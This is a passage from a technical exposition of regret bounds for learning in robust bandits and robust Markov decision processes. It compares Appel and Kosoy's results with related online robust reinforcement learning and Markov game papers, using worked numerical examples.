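The factor of two comes from two kinds of round. In a round where the true hypothesis is within squared distance ε² of the forecast, the regret is at most the coefficient, apart from any overestimate of the reward. In other rounds, this bound is multiplied by the ratio of the squared distance to ε². But the squared distances add up to at most β, which equals ε²T, so these rounds together contribute at most another T times the coefficient. This step needs the softer cutoff. The term α accounts for overestimates of the reward, and 2Tδ accounts for the small chance that one of the estimator's two bounds fails.

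Suppose the class has 1,000 hypotheses, the coefficient equals ε, T is 10,000 and δ is 0.01. Then ε is about 0.035, and the three terms are about 699, 470 and 200, for a total of roughly 1,370 out of a possible 10,000 points. The average is about 0.14 per round. Because the first two terms grow as √T, the average can approach zero over longer runs if δ also shrinks.

For the robust linear bandits of the previous section, the theorem improves on Kosoy's bound. Appel and Kosoy show that the fuzzy coefficient is at most of order

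(1/sine + 1) · R · √(D_W D_Z) · ε

up to logarithmic factors, and that β is of order D_Z ln T. The regret is then of order

D_Z · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(D_W T)

The regret bound for Kosoy's algorithm IUCB had a factor of D_Z² where the new bound has D_Z, so for a problem with 20 unknown parameters, this factor is 20 times smaller. The new bound also grows with the dimension at the same rate as the best bounds for stochastic linear bandits. However, the theorem only limits regret, and Appel and Kosoy do not give an efficient way to find p. Kosoy and Pathak's polynomial-time learner covers only a special case.

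### How close the bounds are

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm, but it is much weaker than the lower bound for single-valued hypotheses. Suppose the fuzzy coefficient shrinks more slowly than ε^p for some p between 0 and 1. Then the worst regret over the class is at least of order

T · dec_fuzzy( (T ln T)^(−1/(2(1−p))) )

The upper bound uses the coefficient at an ε of about T^(−1/2), and the lower bound uses it at a smaller ε. If the coefficient scales as √ε, then p can be anything above 1/2, and the lower bound uses an ε of about 1/T. The coefficient there is about T^(−1/2), so the lower bound is about T · T^(−1/2) = T^(1/2). The upper bound is about T · (T^(−1/2))^(1/2) = T^(3/4). The table ignores logarithms and estimation error.

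| Fuzzy coefficient | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | Does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the middle row, the theorems place the regret for a million rounds between about 1,000 and 32,000 points. They don't determine which class of hypotheses is harder if the two coefficients are similar.

The bounds do settle a simpler question, which Appel and Kosoy describe as characterising power-law learnability. A class is power-law learnable if some algorithm has regret of order T^q or less against every hypothesis in it, for some q below 1. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the agent has an estimator whose errors grow more slowly than T, then E2D achieves such a rate. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can. For example,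 if the coefficient is 1/ln(1/ε), the average regret could still tend to zero, but with ε at 1/√T, the coefficient would be about 0.07 even after a trillion rounds.

### Planning in a robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, gives each state s and action a a set U(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. Aryal and colleagues trace the model to two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. If the agent knows the sets and nature can choose from each one independently (the rectangular case discussed earlier), it can find the plan with the best guarantee by working backwards through the robust Bellman equation:

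V_h(s) = max over a of [ r_h(s, a) + min over P ∈ U_h(s, a) of E_P[ V_{h+1}(s′) ] ]

Here V_h(s) is the reward that the agent can guarantee from step h onwards, starting in state s. An ordinary MDP has the same equation without the minimum.

Suppose a robot has two steps to deliver a cup and gets one point if it succeeds. It can go through the living room, where it reaches the kitchen door with a probability between 0.6 and 0.95 depending on what the people there do, or through the corridor, where the probability is exactly 0.8. At the door it can push, which works with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, or wait for help, which works with probability 0.7. If it doesn't reach the door, it delivers the cup with probability 0.3 whatever it does.

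At the door, pushing guarantees a delivery probability of 0.5 and waiting guarantees 0.7, so the robust value at the door is 0.7. Going through the living room then guarantees 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and taking the corridor guarantees 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The robust plan is to take the corridor and wait. A planner that used single estimates of 0.9 for the living room and 0.8 for pushing would go through the living room and push, and would calculate a delivery probability of 0.75. In the worst case, this plan delivers the cup with probability 0.42.

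### Learning from a simulator and learning from nature

Most research on learning in robust MDPs addresses a different problem from the one Appel and Kosoy study. An engineer trains an agent in a simulator, called the nominal environment, knowing that the real world will differ from it somewhat. In a typical formulation, used in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025), each set U(s, a) is a ball that contains every distribution within a chosen distance σ of the nominal one. The agent practises in the nominal environment, but its regret in each episode is the worst-case value of the best robust policy minus the worst-case value of its own policy.

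*ORVIT* (2025) outlines how this research developed. It began with planning for known sets of environments. Later researchers learned from samples of the nominal environment, using either a simulator they could query at any state or data collected in advance. In work described as online, the agent has neither a simulator nor prior data, so it has to explore the nominal environment by acting in it.

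Even then, the agent has to prepare for events that are rare or absent in training. Suppose the cellar door is always locked in the simulator, but the ball allows a 1% chance that it is open. The robot needs to know what would happen to it in the cellar but can't find out. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that if the worst case can lead to states the nominal environment never reaches, there are robust games in which no algorithm has sublinear regret. Ghosh and colleagues exclude such states by assumption. Their regret bound then depends on a measure of how hard the robust values are to learn and does not grow with the number of states or actions.

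States that are rare in training can cause almost as much trouble as states that are absent. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the mismatch between training and deployment by the supremal visitation ratio. It shows that online learning becomes exponentially hard if this ratio is unbounded. For the bounded case, it gives a computationally efficient algorithm whose regret depends optimally on the ratio and the number of episodes.

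Appel and Kosoy's agent has no simulator and learns from the environment in which it has to perform. Nature picks from the sets during learning, and the sets need not be balls. This removes the problem with the cellar, because the agent's regret counts only the reward it actually receives. If nature never opens the door, the agent doesn't need to know what is behind it. The difficulty is that nature may make favourable choices for a long time and then change, which a nominal environment does not do. Appel and Kosoy found one earlier work on learning from the robust MDP itself, by Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor in 2013. In their paper, each transition either has fixed probabilities or comes from a set that the agent already knows.

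### The bound for finitely many states

Appel and Kosoy apply the regret theorem to robust MDPs by treating each episode as one round, in which the agent's action is its policy. The hypothesis class contains every robust MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, subject to a limit on the rewards. This class is too large for a market with one bettor per hypothesis, because a credal set can have infinitely many corners.

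They therefore replace each robust MDP with a simpler one that keeps only what the agent needs for its plan. In every state, the simpler hypothesis specifies one action and gives a lower bound c on the expected reward plus the value of the next state after that action. It puts no limits on what happens after any other action. For the robot at the start, the specified action is to take the corridor, the door has value 0.7, the other outcome has value 0.3, and c is 0.62. The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original. The agent therefore doesn't need to learn the shape of the full sets to do as well as someone who knew them.

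With an estimator built for these hypotheses and a distance suited to them, the coefficient is of order √(HSA) · ε, and the total estimation error β is of order HS², ignoring logarithms. The theorem then gives a regret of order

H √(S³AT)

over T episodes. The earlier bound, from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, was of order H² (SAT²)^(1/3). So the new bound grows as T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3), but it also grows much faster with the number of states.

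The two bounds use different reward scales. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to one per step, so the total for an episode can reach H. Appel and Kosoy require that nature has at least one way to behave under which the expected reward over the rest of an episode never exceeds one. This difference accounts for one of the two factors of H in the older bound. If we divide the older bound by that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T is greater than S⁷A, which means more than 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T.

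### Opponents who choose at the same time

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that these two results also differ in timing, because Appel and Kosoy's nature picks its distribution after the agent has acted, whereas Tian and colleagues' opponent chooses at the same time as the agent. Suppose the agent wins a point by picking whichever of two cups hides a coin. If the opponent places the coin without seeing the pick, the agent can guarantee half a point on average by choosing at random. If nature can move the coin after seeing the pick, the guarantee is zero. An agent that never finds the coin in 1,000 rounds therefore has a regret of 500 measured against the first guarantee and 0 against the second.

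The weaker standard is reasonable for a robot on a slippery floor, because the floor acts on the move the robot actually makes. It is too lenient for games in which both players move at once, so Appel and Kosoy's bound does not improve on the older one that Tian and colleagues proved for those games.

Liu and colleagues also propose a more demanding benchmark, the reward that the agent could have guaranteed against an opponent limited in each state to the strategies that the real opponent used there at some point. If the opponent never changes its policy, this is the usual best-reply benchmark, so an agent with low regret has to exploit a weak opponent instead of earning only the value of the game. Their algorithm has regret of order √T against a fixed opponent and T^(2/3) in the worst case.

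The same four researchers then removed the gap. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, reach a regret of order

H^(3/2) S √(AT)

against any opponent, with up to one point of loss per step. This is within a factor of √(HS) of the best known lower bound, again ignoring logarithms. They explain that the earlier methods suffered from out-of-date averages, much like the over-optimistic estimator above. Suppose a state causes no loss in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of one in the remaining 10,000. A running average never rises above 0.01, so the method that relies on it adds up at most 100 points of expected loss while the agent loses 10,000.

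Their new algorithm keeps many tables of predicted losses, each with one number per state, and uses the total loss of each episode to learn how much weight to give each table. It also adjusts these weights separately in each state, so that outdated predictions for later states can't make the current choice look much better than it is. There can be as many as (HT + 1)^S tables, which is about 10³⁷ for ten states, five steps and 1,000 episodes, so no computer could run the algorithm as it stands. Appel and Kosoy's result has the same unsolved computational problem. Neither result implies the other. Liu and colleagues use a stronger benchmark, but their opponent can't react to the agent's action within a step.

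Other researchers keep the best policy in hindsight as the benchmark and restrict the adversary instead. With no restriction, the lower bound that Tian and colleagues proved is of order √(2^H T) or T, whichever is smaller, so with 30 steps per episode, regret can grow in proportion to T for the first billion episodes. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, assume that the transitions are adversarial at only Λ fixed steps of each episode and follow fixed probabilities at the others. Their regret bound is of order

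H · S^Λ · √( S A^(Λ+1) T )

The exponential factor in the bound now depends on the number of adversarial steps instead of the length of the episode. With ten states and four actions, each additional adversarial step multiplies the bound by 20. If the agent doesn't know which steps are adversarial, a bound still holds, but it grows as T^(2/3).
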